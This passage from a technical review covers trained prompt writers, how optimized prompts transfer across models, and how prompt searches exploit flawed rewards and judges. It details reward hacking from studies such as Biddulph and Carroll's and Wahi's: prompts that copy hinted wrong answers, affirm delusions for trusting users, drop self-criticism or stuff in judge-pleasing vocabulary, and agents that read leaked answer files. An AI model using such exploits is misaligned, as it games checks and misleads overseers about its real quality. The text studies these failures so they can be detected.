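Models trained this way can rediscover familiar prompting techniques. In *PRL*, Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025) rewarded correct answers and formatting but did not reward the use of worked examples. The prompt-writing model's early prompts for classifying film reviews contained only instructions. By training step 1,200, the best prompt also included two invented reviews with correct labels.

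### Why the rewrites stay readable

RLPrompt also used reinforcement learning, and it produced mostly gibberish. Kong and colleagues give two reasons why PRewrite doesn't. Their rewriter started as PaLM 2-S, a capable language model that already wrote sensible instructions, and the training penalizes it for moving away from that starting point. With this penalty, the reward for writing the prompt p from the input x is

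R = score − η · log( π(p | x) / π₀(p | x) )

Here π is the probability the rewriter now gives the prompt, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the rewriter's own prompts is the KL divergence, which Melamed and colleagues also used for evil twins.

Suppose η is 0.2 and the rewriter now produces a certain prompt half the time. If the starting model would have written it one time in 20, the penalty is 0.2 · log 10, or about 0.46. If the prompt is a nonsense string that the starting model would have written one time in a billion, the penalty is about 4.0, and the string would need a much higher score to offset it. A capable starting model also helps more directly, because it almost never writes such strings, and training can't reward a prompt that the rewriter never produces.

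Kong and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately. Singhal and colleagues set the penalty to zero, and the prompt they published from their training was still readable. It instructs the model never to guess, to avoid phrases such as "I think", and to verify the answer before giving it. A capable starting model may therefore be enough to keep prompts readable, at least in a short run like theirs, which lasted 50 steps and trained only a small set of added weights.

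PRewrite helped most where the starting prompt did badly. The table shows the percentage of answers PaLM 2-S got right with the starting instruction and with the best of ten rewrites, which was chosen using separate examples.

| Task | Starting instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Topics of news stories | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| Factual questions | 24.1 | 30.2 |
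| Grade-school math | 29.9 | 53.6 |

The starting instruction for math was the single word "SOLUTION", so it was easy to improve on. For factual questions, the rewritten prompt specified a maximum of 15 words and included an example of a two-word answer. Only exact matches counted as correct, so part of the gain on these questions may come from shorter answers rather than better knowledge. Kong and colleagues used only PaLM 2 models and did not test whether a rewrite made for one model helps another.

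### Promptist and Black-Box Prompt Optimization

Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a rewriter called Promptist for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They first had GPT-2 imitate prompts that experienced users had written, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward, apart from a KL penalty, is

(aesthetic score of the new image − aesthetic score of the old image) + min(20c − 5.6, 0)

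The aesthetic score comes from a small program that predicts how people would rate a picture. The number c measures how well the new image matches the user's original request, according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. There is no penalty when c is 0.28 or higher, and the penalty is 0.4 when c is 0.26.

Promptist mostly adds style words. It turned "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" into the same sentence followed by "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation", which names an illustrator and a website for digital artists. On requests from real users, Promptist raised the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 6.26, compared with 5.87 for prompts engineered by people. The score for matching the request fell from 0.28 to 0.26 with both Promptist's prompts and the engineered ones.

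Hao and colleagues also used Promptist with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The reward rose by 0.38 for users' requests and by 0.48 for ordinary image captions, almost exactly as much as on version 1.4. Promptist transferred successfully, but the two generators are very similar and the scorer was the same.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, aimed from the start to build a rewriter that would suit any chat model. They collected about 14,000 requests, each with one answer that people or an AI had preferred and one they had rejected. They had ChatGPT describe how the two answers differed and rewrite the request to ask for the qualities of the preferred one. They then trained a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters to imitate these rewrites, using no reinforcement learning.

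GPT-4 compared the answers to the original and rewritten requests. Answers to the rewritten requests won more often than they lost on all five commercial models tested, by 22.0 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 20.5 for Google's text-bison, 12.9 for Claude Instant 1.2, 10.1 for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the requests without having learned from the preferences, the margin for GPT-3.5's answers was only 4.6 points.

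It is unsurprising that the gains are broad, because training never fitted the rewriter to one model's weaknesses. The rewrites often ask for explanations or more complete answers, which any chat model can provide. But a judging model may score long answers higher, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain is real. A clear fault of the rewriter was that, when a prompt asked for a summary of a passage, it tended to change the passage as well as the instruction.

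### Advice for each case

Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor that writes new advice for every case. They trained it with inexpensive frozen models, then used it with stronger models from the same companies. The table compares each model with and without advice.

| Task and measure | Model used in training | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8 → 76.8 | GPT-5.2: 67.2 → 85.6 |
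| Translation from Kalamang, chrF score | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Coding tasks, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |

For the tax questions, the model makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the model revises its answer. Untrained advice lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 52.0%, so a second attempt alone can't explain the gain on that model. GPT-5.2 with advice was compared with GPT-5.2 working alone, so the chance to revise may account for some of its larger gain.

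The tax test has only 25 cases, so GPT-4.1 mini's gain of 12 points equals three cases, and GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points equals four or five. The percentages are consistent with an average of five runs over the same cases. Repeated runs reduce random variation in the answers, but they don't make the cases more representative.

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with very few speakers. The chrF score measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and a human expert scored 51.6. GEPA, given as many graded attempts as the trained advisor, left GPT-4o mini's score unchanged at 33.0. The advisor did much better, possibly because its weights can store much more about a language than a single prompt can.

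The coding tasks all come from one software project. An untrained advisor whose instructions stressed efficiency reduced Flash's average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but Flash then solved only 52.6% of the tasks instead of 61.2%. To prevent this, the reward for training is zero for an unsolved task and

0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − steps) / 40

for a solved one. The trained advisor kept nearly all of the time saved and brought the success rate back to 61.2%. Its advice also became more concrete. For one problem, the untrained advisor had listed general steps for debugging, while the trained one gave the exact command for finding the relevant code. The paper's abstract states a 24.6% reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the figure for Flash. Gemini 3 Pro's reduction is 17%.

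Asawa and colleagues also moved their advisors to models from other companies.

| Task and measure | Model used in training | Other company's model | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from Kalamang, chrF score | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Coding tasks, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Reviews of the right length, reward | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.433 | 0.836 |

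In the last task, the model writes reviews for five people, each with a preferred length that the request doesn't mention. One wants ten words and another wants a thousand. The advisor learns these preferences from the reward alone and then, for example, tells the model to write "about 8-10 words". This advice is a general improvement, like the railway's line about the holiday timetable, because any model that can follow a length instruction can use it.

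### When the recipient already knows the advice

If the railway company switched to a model that already knew the holiday timetable, adding the line to the prompt would barely raise that model's score, even though the line would still be correct. A small gain on a new model can therefore mean that the model had little headroom, which is researchers' term for room to improve.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a simple formula separates this from a poor fit. Let a be the share of cases that the recipient gets right alone, f the share of its failures that the advice fixes, and h the share of its successes that the advice spoils. Then

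gain = (1 − a) · f − a · h

Suppose the source model gets half the cases right, and the advice fixes 40% of its failures without spoiling any correct answers. The gain is 20 points. A stronger recipient that gets 90% right and benefits in the same way gains only 4 points, because it has fewer failures to fix. Another recipient gets half the cases right and also has 40% of its failures fixed, but the advice spoils 32% of its correct answers, so it gains 4 points too. The advice suits the stronger recipient but is partly wrong for the other one. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the average gain, so they have to look at which answers changed.

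Differences in room for improvement probably explain much of the Kalamang result. Advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 40.2 to 45.1, and GPT-5's from 46.2 to 47.8. Models with lower initial scores gained more, and all three ended up at a similar level, as expected if the advisor has a fixed amount of knowledge about the language. Asawa and colleagues likewise suggest that GPT-5 had few gaps left for the advice to fill.

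But GPT-5 had not reached the human expert's score. The advice closed about 69% of the gap to that score for GPT-4o mini and only about 30% for GPT-5. The advisor may also have learned phrasing that works especially well on GPT-4o mini. Training another advisor directly with GPT-5 would help separate these explanations. A large improvement would mean that the original advice suited GPT-5 poorly, while a small one would mean that training probably had little to add. Asawa and colleagues did not run this test, but they estimated that training with such a model would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars.

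Results on other tasks support the headroom explanation. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the trained advisor brought no significant improvement even for GPT-4o mini, the model it was trained with. But the advice helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lot in matching the reviewers' preferred lengths, which no model could know in advance.

### Moving the writer instead of the prompt

The transferred gain defined at the start of the subject concerns one finished prompt. For a writer W trained with model A, the corresponding quantity on model B is

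average over cases x of [ s(B, x, W(x)) − s(B, x, p₀) ]

where s is the score on one case, W(x) is the text that the writer produces for it, and p₀ is the baseline prompt. The writer can produce text that it never wrote during training, so a good result doesn't show that any particular prompt made for A would help B.

The difference between the two kinds of transfer depends on what the advisor sees. For translation and reviews, the advisor sees only the case, so it would give the same advice to any model. Its success on other models shows that the text itself transfers. For tax questions, the advisor sees the recipient's first attempt before giving advice. For coding tasks, it writes its first advice from the task alone, then sees the recipient's actions after every five steps. In both settings, it can respond to mistakes that the source model never made. GPT-5.2's gain is therefore evidence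 that the advisor learned something useful about taxes or checking calculations, but not that advice written for GPT-4.1 mini would have helped GPT-5.2.

Singhal and colleagues' prompt-writing model also sees the recipient model's work. They trained it with gpt-oss-20b on a collection of puzzles, then had it read ten graded attempts by each new model and write a prompt for that model. They repeated this with ten sets of attempts. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from the starting prompt.

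| Model receiving the prompts | Average of ten prompts |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (used in training) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | −3.4 |

The skill transferred well to the larger model in the same family but hardly at all to the others. Limited headroom could explain small gains but not losses, so the writer seems to have learned habits that suit the gpt-oss models. The puzzles may have encouraged this, because Singhal and colleagues chose tasks on which gpt-oss-20b does much better when it reasons for longer, and they ran it at its lowest reasoning setting. A prompt that forbids guessing might help mainly by getting the model to reason more. Claude Haiku 4.5 already had a large reasoning allowance, but the other models that lost accuracy also ran at a low setting.

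It is also unclear how much of the larger model's 12.3-point gain comes from training the writer. Without training, the same writer raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 5.5 points. For the new models, Singhal and colleagues report results only for the trained writer, so any competent language model that read the failed attempts might have produced some of the gain.

For GPT-5-nano, the best of the ten prompts gained 8.5 points. This gain is partly luck because Singhal and colleagues picked the best prompt by its score on the test questions. Still, a user could generate ten prompts with the writer and choose among them using separate examples, which is another advantage over having a single prompt.

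*Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) describes another trained writer that transfers only partly. The writer, trained with Qwen3-4B, produces structured notes to help a frozen model. It also helped other models somewhat, but the result on a DeepSeek model based on Llama-3.1-8B was 27.9%, compared with 44.8% for the original pairing. The researchers attribute the weaker transfer to training for one model and suggest training with several at once.

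### Testing image prompts on other generators

*PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) tested its finished prompts on several image generators. The method searches for a readable prompt that makes the generator FLUX.2-klein reproduce a target picture, without training a model to write prompts. A vision-language model writes ten descriptions of the picture, then combines and edits the better ones over five rounds. The score is the similarity between the target and the generated images. The baseline is the best of 60 descriptions that the same vision-language model writes at once.

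They then gave the finished prompts to two other generators, SD3.5-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. Each row of the table covers prompts optimized for a different measure of similarity. It shows their average advantage over the baseline on that measure, in hundredths, across five collections of 100 pictures. The published scores have only two decimals, so these averages are approximate.

| Similarity measure | FLUX.2-klein (source) | SD3.5-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
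|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +4.8 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| BLIP | +3.6 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| DreamSim | +1.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| SigLIP | +4.0 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

Buchnick and colleagues conclude that the improvement isn't specific to the generator used in the search. The average advantage stays positive in every row, but only about a sixth to two fifths of it remains when the prompts are used with another generator. SDXL-Turbo, at least, had room for a larger gain. Searching directly on it raised the BLIP score by about 0.038 over the baseline, compared with 0.014 for the transferred prompts. Much of the original gain therefore seems specific to the generator used in the search. Some of it may also be luck, since the search kept prompts that had scored well on just three generated images.

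The gain also shrinks when the generator stays the same but the measure changes. On FLUX.2-klein, the prompts optimized for CLIP similarity scored about one hundredth below the baseline on DreamSim in all five collections, although DreamSim is designed to match human judgments. In 956 comparisons of images from FLUX.2-klein, people judged the evolved prompt's image closer to the target 54.5% of the time, a modest improvement overall. For portraits of celebrities, they chose the evolved prompt's image only 43.8% of the time, even though each measure rose when the search optimized for it. With 192 comparisons, that result could be due to chance, but it shows why similarity scores need to be checked against human judgments.

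This kind of check matters even more for an aesthetic scorer, which doesn't compare the image with a target. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Promptist often adds similar endings to different requests. They used the same two scores, for aesthetics and relevance, to train a rewriter that produces more varied prompts, and report that it also works with other image generators.

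If the aesthetic scorer overrates the polished look of digital paintings, words such as "artstation" will raise the score on every generator that can produce that look. A test that changes the generator but keeps the scorer would then count an exploit as a general improvement, as happened with long, confident summaries and the teacher's grader. Using CLIP to score relevance gives only limited protection, because the aesthetic scorer is a simple formula applied to CLIP's description of the image. A flaw in CLIP could therefore affect both scores.

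Promptist's gains are probably not just an exploit of this kind. Three annotators who had no part in the training generally preferred its images to those from the original requests and, by a smaller margin, to those from engineered prompts. But an attractive image may not be what the user wanted. Promptist added "digital painting", "concept art" and "illustration" to "The roof is wet from the rain", which is unhelpful if the user needs a photograph. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts their rewriter learned to imitate favor artwork over realistic photographs.

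Scores based on an image's content are harder to raise with style words. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) used a general language model to rewrite requests for the image generator SD3.5-Medium, and a vision-language model to check how many of each request's requirements the image met. When a request needed only more detail, rewriting raised the share of requirements met from 69.3% to 72.1%. When the generator had to infer something that the request didn't state, the share rose from 37.7% to 50.8%. For example, when asked for a cherry tree in winter, the generator drew spring blossoms until the rewriter specified bare branches.

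## Prompts optimized for a flawed reward or judge

Adding "artstation" to a request can raise an image's aesthetic score without giving the user a better picture. Prompts for written answers can also raise scores without improving the answers, and they are often readable, which makes them look less suspicious than a nonsense string. A fluent instruction that raises the score on several models looks like a general improvement, even if the answers have stayed the same or got worse.

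### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward J(p) is the average quality of a model's answers with the prompt p, and the proxy reward Ĵ(p) is their average score. The gap between them is

g(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p)

which makes sense only if both rewards use the same scale. The teacher's grader, which favors long and confident summaries, gives a simple example. Suppose the teacher also marks the summaries carefully by hand, and both sets of marks run from 0 to 1. The figures are invented.

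| Prompt | Proxy reward Ĵ | True reward J | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| "List the main events in order." | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| "Write at length and never express doubt." | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

An optimizer that is given only Ĵ will choose the last prompt, which produces the worst summaries. The constant gap of 0.10 in the first two rows does no harm because, as Wahi points out, a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The ranking can become wrong when the gap grows for the kind of answer that the search favors.

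Nobody can measure J exactly, so researchers estimate it with expert ratings or a separate set of tests, which can also be wrong.

### Overoptimization

The best-known evidence that the two rewards can diverge comes from reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate an answer. Wahi cites a 2023 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that a reward model's score can keep rising after an independent measure of quality has begun to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization.

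A small calculation in the same paper shows how it can happen. Wahi imagines a model that gives only five different answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the common answers and badly wrong about the rare ones. Now let the model answer n times and keep the answer with the highest proxy reward. These are the resulting averages:

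| Attempts n | Proxy reward Ĵ | True reward J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With a few attempts, selection mostly replaces the useless answer a with b or c, so both rewards rise. With many attempts, it nearly always picks d or e, and quality collapses while the proxy approaches its maximum. A test of the scorer on ordinary answers would turn up d or e in only one case in 25.

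In another version of the calculation, the proxy overrates the most common answer, and quality drops from the start instead of rising first. In that case, a prompt can lower quality without steering the model toward anything unusual.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that current models are still easy to exploit with reinforcement learning when they judge math answers without special preparation. The judges accepted ordinary wrong solutions that contained no text designed to manipulate them.

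### A prompt that copied a judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the production system whose scores rose without its work improving. The system reviews legal and commercial documents. A model decides whether each clause breaks a rule, quotes the offending text and explains its decision. A judging model then compares the explanation with a human reviewer's.

The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision in finding defects did not change.

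Some of the explanations behind the 23.1% may already have been sound. Wahi describes another case in which a judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. The new preamble may therefore have partly offset the judge's error of failing correct explanations, but the higher pass rate still didn't reflect better reviewing.

The size of the jump is uncertain. Wahi measured each pass rate once and gives no figures for precision. The suites that score explanations separately have at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% must mean three out of 13. But 80.0% isn't a possible share of 13, so the two rates apparently cover different sets of cases. The mechanism is still easy to follow, and nearly any model could write the same preamble.

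### Three rewards with built-in flaws

A reliable measure of J is rarely available for production incidents. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built three tasks in which they knew both rewards, because they had put the flaw into the proxy themselves. They ran GEPA, which revises prompts using records of a model's attempts, on a frozen Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took turns writing the revisions. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same proxies with reinforcement learning.

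The first task uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Half of the questions come with a hint toward a wrong answer. The proxy rewards the hinted answer on these questions and the correct answer on the rest, while the true reward always goes to the correct answer. The six kinds of hint include a user's stated opinion, a black square next to one option, and a snippet of code that appears to check the answer.

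In the second task, simulated users ask whether a delusional idea is true, for example that streetlights are watching them. Notes from past conversations show whether each user trusts AI blindly or checks what it says. For skeptical users, the proxy rewards sensible behavior, such as offering a realistic explanation and showing empathy, but for trusting users it rewards agreement with the delusion. The true reward applies the criteria for skeptical users to everyone.

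In the third task, a word puzzle, the model has to connect two words through a short chain in which each neighboring pair belongs to a common phrase, then list every reason its links might be invalid. GPT-5-mini grades the chain after reading the whole response, including the self-criticism. An honest list of weaknesses can therefore lead the grader to reject the chain, and a model scores higher if it praises its own work. Half of the true reward comes from grading the chain again with all commentary removed, and the other half from whether the response contains real self-criticism.

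The next table describes the prompt with the highest proxy reward for each of the six kinds of hint and each of the other tasks. The exploitation rate is the share of opportunities in which the model took the shortcut.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with hints (six prompts) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
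| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

A model that copies every wrong hint earns no true reward on half of the questions, so a true reward of 0.4 means that it still answered about four in five of the others correctly. The prompts led it to exploit the flaw selectively, which would be hard to notice in a test without hints.

### How openly the prompts described the exploit

These eight prompts are the most successful, so they overstate how often the searches found the exploit. The table below covers all the prompts that Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 check, including many that a better prompt later replaced. GPT-5 judged whether each prompt openly described the exploit. The counts in the last two columns follow from the error rates Biddulph and Carroll published for this monitor.

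| Task | Prompts | Exploitation rate above 20% | Of these, openly describe the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with hints | 632 | 576 | 573 |
| Delusional ideas | 86 | 39 | 34 |
| Word chains | 99 | 60 | 29 |

For the first two tasks, nearly every prompt that caused exploitation explicitly described the exploit. One prompt told the model to look for an answer tag in the question's metadata and copy the letter inside it. The word-chain prompts were less explicit, partly because a model can leave out self-criticism without being told to.

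Biddulph and Carroll compared the prompts with the written reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, two people checked GPT-5's verdicts on 15 prompts and 15 pieces of reasoning, all from cases where the model used the exploit. Each cell gives the number that openly described the exploit according to GPT-5, the first person and the second person, in that order.

| Task | Optimized prompts | Reasoning after reinforcement learning |
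|---|---|---|
| Questions with hints | 15, 15, 15 | 13, 12, 11 |
| Delusional ideas | 8, 11, 11 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Word chains | 9, 8, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |

These samples deliberately mix frequent and less frequent exploitation, so they don't give overall rates. Among prompts and trained models that exploited the word-chain grader in more than 60% of cases, the prompts from searches told to look for exploits described the exploit 93% of the time, compared with 1% for the trained models' reasoning. On delusional ideas, the most exploitative trained models mentioned the exploit in 45% of cases. That figure depends on the monitor, and Biddulph and Carroll estimate it would be about 75% with Claude Opus 5 instead of GPT-5.

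The comparison favors prompts by design. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that need no step-by-step reasoning, so a trained model can carry them out without writing anything about them. GEPA can't change the weights, so any exploit it finds has to be written in the prompt. For exploits that require planning, such as complicated ones in programming tasks, Biddulph and Carroll expect the model's written reasoning to be about as revealing as prompts.

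Prompt searches can also miss exploits. On two of the three tasks, no prompt reached the proxy reward that reinforcement learning achieved.

### Searches that were told to look for exploits

In three of the four versions of the search, Biddulph and Carroll told the writing model to include strategies that exploit the reward, and explained that this would help them find flaws in a simulated environment. They added this request because the writing models seemed reluctant to propose exploits.

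Without the request, the results for questions with hints were almost the same. On the other two tasks, ordinary GEPA found the exploit much less often, and only one run out of nine on each task exceeded a 60% exploitation rate. The prompts from the word-chain run that exceeded 60% described the exploit only 32% of the time, compared with 93% for searches with the request.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that an ordinary search can find an easy exploit and state it plainly, but much weaker evidence about subtle exploits, which people would most need help finding. A writing model's tendency to avoid exploits may partly protect an ordinary search, but the searches still produced prompts instructing Qwen to copy wrong answers.

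### Removing the exploit from the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll next had Gemini 3 Pro delete the passages that led to exploitation and keep the rest. On average across the tasks, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model used the exploit less often. One prompt had contained instructions to follow any code that seemed to check the answer and to give the answer in a fixed format. Only the format instruction remained.

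They give exact averages for the word chains. Gemini received either a description of this exploit or only a general definition of exploiting a scorer.

| Word-chain prompts | True reward | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| As optimized | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| After deletion, with the exploit described | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| After deletion, with a general definition | 0.412 | 43.4% |

The rise of 0.1 in true reward came from the honest self-criticism that the edited prompts restored, while the chains stayed about as good as before. Half of the true reward is for self-criticism, and the exploitation rate here is the share of responses without it. Excluding that half, the average chain score was about 0.25 before the deletion and 0.23 after it.

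The general definition barely helped because Gemini didn't recognize that an instruction to leave out criticism was an exploit. It had only the system prompt, not the message in which the user asks for criticism. Whoever edits a prompt this way needs to know what the task requires and, ideally, what errors the scorer makes.

### Why the scorer has to change

Suppose somebody now gives an exploitative prompt to another model and scores the answers in the same way. For any model M with baseline prompt p₀, the measured gain splits into two parts:

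Ĵ(M, p) − Ĵ(M, p₀) = [ J(M, p) − J(M, p₀) ] + [ g(M, p) − g(M, p₀) ]

The first bracket is the real improvement and the second is the growth of the gap. The experiment measures only their sum, even if it is repeated on ten more models. To separate the two parts, the tester has to score the answers with a method that doesn't have the same flaw.

The gain may also disappear on the new model even when the scorer is flawed. In one version of the questions with hints, the conversation contains an earlier wrong answer, and the proxy rewards the model for repeating it. Qwen often didn't repeat it, even when the prompt told it to, because the user's message said not to rely on the previous response. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted that sentence and reran one such prompt with the same scorer, the proxy reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

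Wahi notes that new test questions can reveal memorized cases, but a shortcut that works on the judge in general will work on the new questions too.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to optimize the prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Language models scored whether each cited source was relevant and supported the claim, and a wrong answer reduced the whole score to zero. On 500 tasks about topics not used in the optimization, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain persisted when a judge from another model family scored the reports, so it probably didn't depend on the quirks of the original judges.

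A second judge is informative only if the optimizer has no access to it, since a search can optimize for two judges just as it can for one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this rule by using a large judging model only for evaluation and never for training.

A second judging model may share the first one's biases. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews earlier findings that judging models favor longer answers, attractive layout and claims attributed to an authority, even when the attribution is false. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that grading instructions optimized on one judging model also shifted the verdicts of other models. Judges that share a bias, such as one toward long answers, can therefore agree on a wrong verdict.

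Changing the flawed part of the scorer therefore matters more than changing the judge model. The true reward for word chains still uses GPT-5-mini as the judge, but leaves out the model's praise of its own work. A different judge that read the praise might also have rewarded it. For the questions with hints, the flaw is in the answer key, so every scorer that uses the key will repeat it.

In one system that Wahi describes, a program that converted reviewers' comments into labels for the answer key marked some faulty contracts as compliant. When the model correctly reported that tax clauses were missing, the judge counted this as a mistake because it graded against those labels. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the prompt. Replacing the judge would not have helped, but a person could have found the error by reading a few of the original comments.

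Wahi also found a check that needs no second scorer. On a set of 47 contract cases, some agents had found files with the expected answers and scored 100%, compared with 68.1% once they lost access to the files. One case revealed the leak because its expected answer was an authoring mistake, which said that a full stop in a standard preamble broke the rules. The agents gave that answer even though no honest reading of the contract supports it. Wahi now includes such impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This detects leaked answers, but it wouldn't reveal a judge's bias toward certain vocabulary.

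### What a reader can find in the prompt

Reading the winning prompt takes a few minutes and is enough to catch the plainest exploits, such as an instruction to copy the answer from the metadata. In another of Wahi's cases, an optimizer replaced a judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unusable, so the evaluation program filled in 3 out of 5 for every score. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier, scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the empty prompt won. A person noticed the problem because the placeholder was visible in the prompt.

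But a harmful instruction can look harmless. Biddulph and Carroll found that a prompt asking only for jargon such as "Neurological" and "Quantum" led Qwen to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another prompt described the model as a logic engine that works with a grading script, which made it copy the script's answer more often. In an earlier version of the word puzzle, some prompts banned weak links but also required chains of exactly three words. When Qwen couldn't satisfy both demands, it usually gave a weak link without saying it was weak. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice most such passages. That may be true of someone who already suspects an exploit, but other readers might miss them, because GEPA's prompts can run to thousands of characters of mostly sensible advice.

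An optimized prompt can contain memorized answers that don't raise its score. Nearly half of the words in Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt were memorized answers to training questions, but a direct test showed that these earned no extra reward, even on the questions they came from. The prompt's score rose by 0.202 on the 24 examples used to choose it but by only 0.079 on new topics. One would expect such a gap from memorization, but Lumer and colleagues attribute it to choosing the best of several prompts on a small set with a noisy judge.

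A prompt also does not reveal an exploit that the model uses without being told to. In the first version of the word puzzle, Qwen rarely criticized its own chains under any system prompt, so optimization did not favor prompts that mentioned self-criticism. The proxy was just as flawed, but reading the prompt would not have revealed the flaw.

Sometimes a reader can't settle the question from the wording, even in principle. Wahi gives the example of a numerical limit in a rule for contracts. A limit taken from a professional standard will also be right for new contracts, but one that the optimizer inferred from three failed test cases may be wrong for the next case. The sentence in the prompt is identical either way, so a reader has to know where the number came from.

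Wahi's own system includes a language model that reviews every proposed edit before the system applies it. Over about 50 rounds of optimization, six edits that the reviewer approved lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A person who sees only an edit's text faces the same difficulty in predicting its effect.

Deleting a suspicious passage and rerunning the prompt is a more reliable way to tell whether the passage is an exploit than reading alone. If the proxy reward drops but an independent measure of quality doesn't, the passage was probably an exploit. If neither changes, it was padding. Biddulph and Carroll automated the search for padding by removing pieces of a prompt and measuring the proxy reward each time. On all three tasks, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter prompts described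 the exploit as openly as the originals.

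## What a cross-model test can and cannot show

A cross-model test can miss other problems besides a flawed scorer. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, a July 2026 study of visual prompts, illustrates several. The argument that prompts fitted to one model's quirks would fail on another comes from this study.

The optimizer in that study, Qwen3.5-9B, describes each picture on which the target model failed, without seeing the correct answer. It then summarizes what the target tends to miss and rewrites the prompt. Its prompt for chart questions, for example, includes an instruction to read the axis labels, units and legend before comparing values. The researchers optimized prompts on three other models and ran those prompts unchanged on Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

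| Where the prompts came from | Accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|
| New method, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5 |
| New method, on LLaVA-1.6-7B | 72.1 |
| New method, on Phi-3.5-vision | 73.1 |
| New method, on Qwen3.5-4B itself | 75.0 |
| TextGrad, on Qwen3.5-4B itself | 70.3 |
| DSPy, on Qwen3.5-4B itself | 72.0 |

The transferred prompts beat TextGrad, the rival optimizer, in 20 of the 24 comparisons on individual benchmarks, so they contain some advice that helps more than one model.

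Prompts that transfer between models may still have quirks specific to the model they were optimized on. The new method led TextGrad by 4.7 points when it ran on Qwen3.5-4B itself, but only a quarter to three-fifths of that lead remained when Qwen3.5-4B used prompts from another model. The rest probably reflects fit to the model used in the search. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the source model most closely related to Qwen3.5-4B, yet its prompts transferred worst.

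Testing on other models can't show whether the optimizer, which has access to the correct answers while summarizing errors, overfitted to the datasets. The researchers take the result as an answer to that concern too, but all the models answered questions from the same eight benchmarks under the same scoring rules. If the scoring rules accept "left lung" but mark "the left lung field" as wrong, a prompt that specifies the accepted phrasing will raise every model's score without helping any of them interpret images better.

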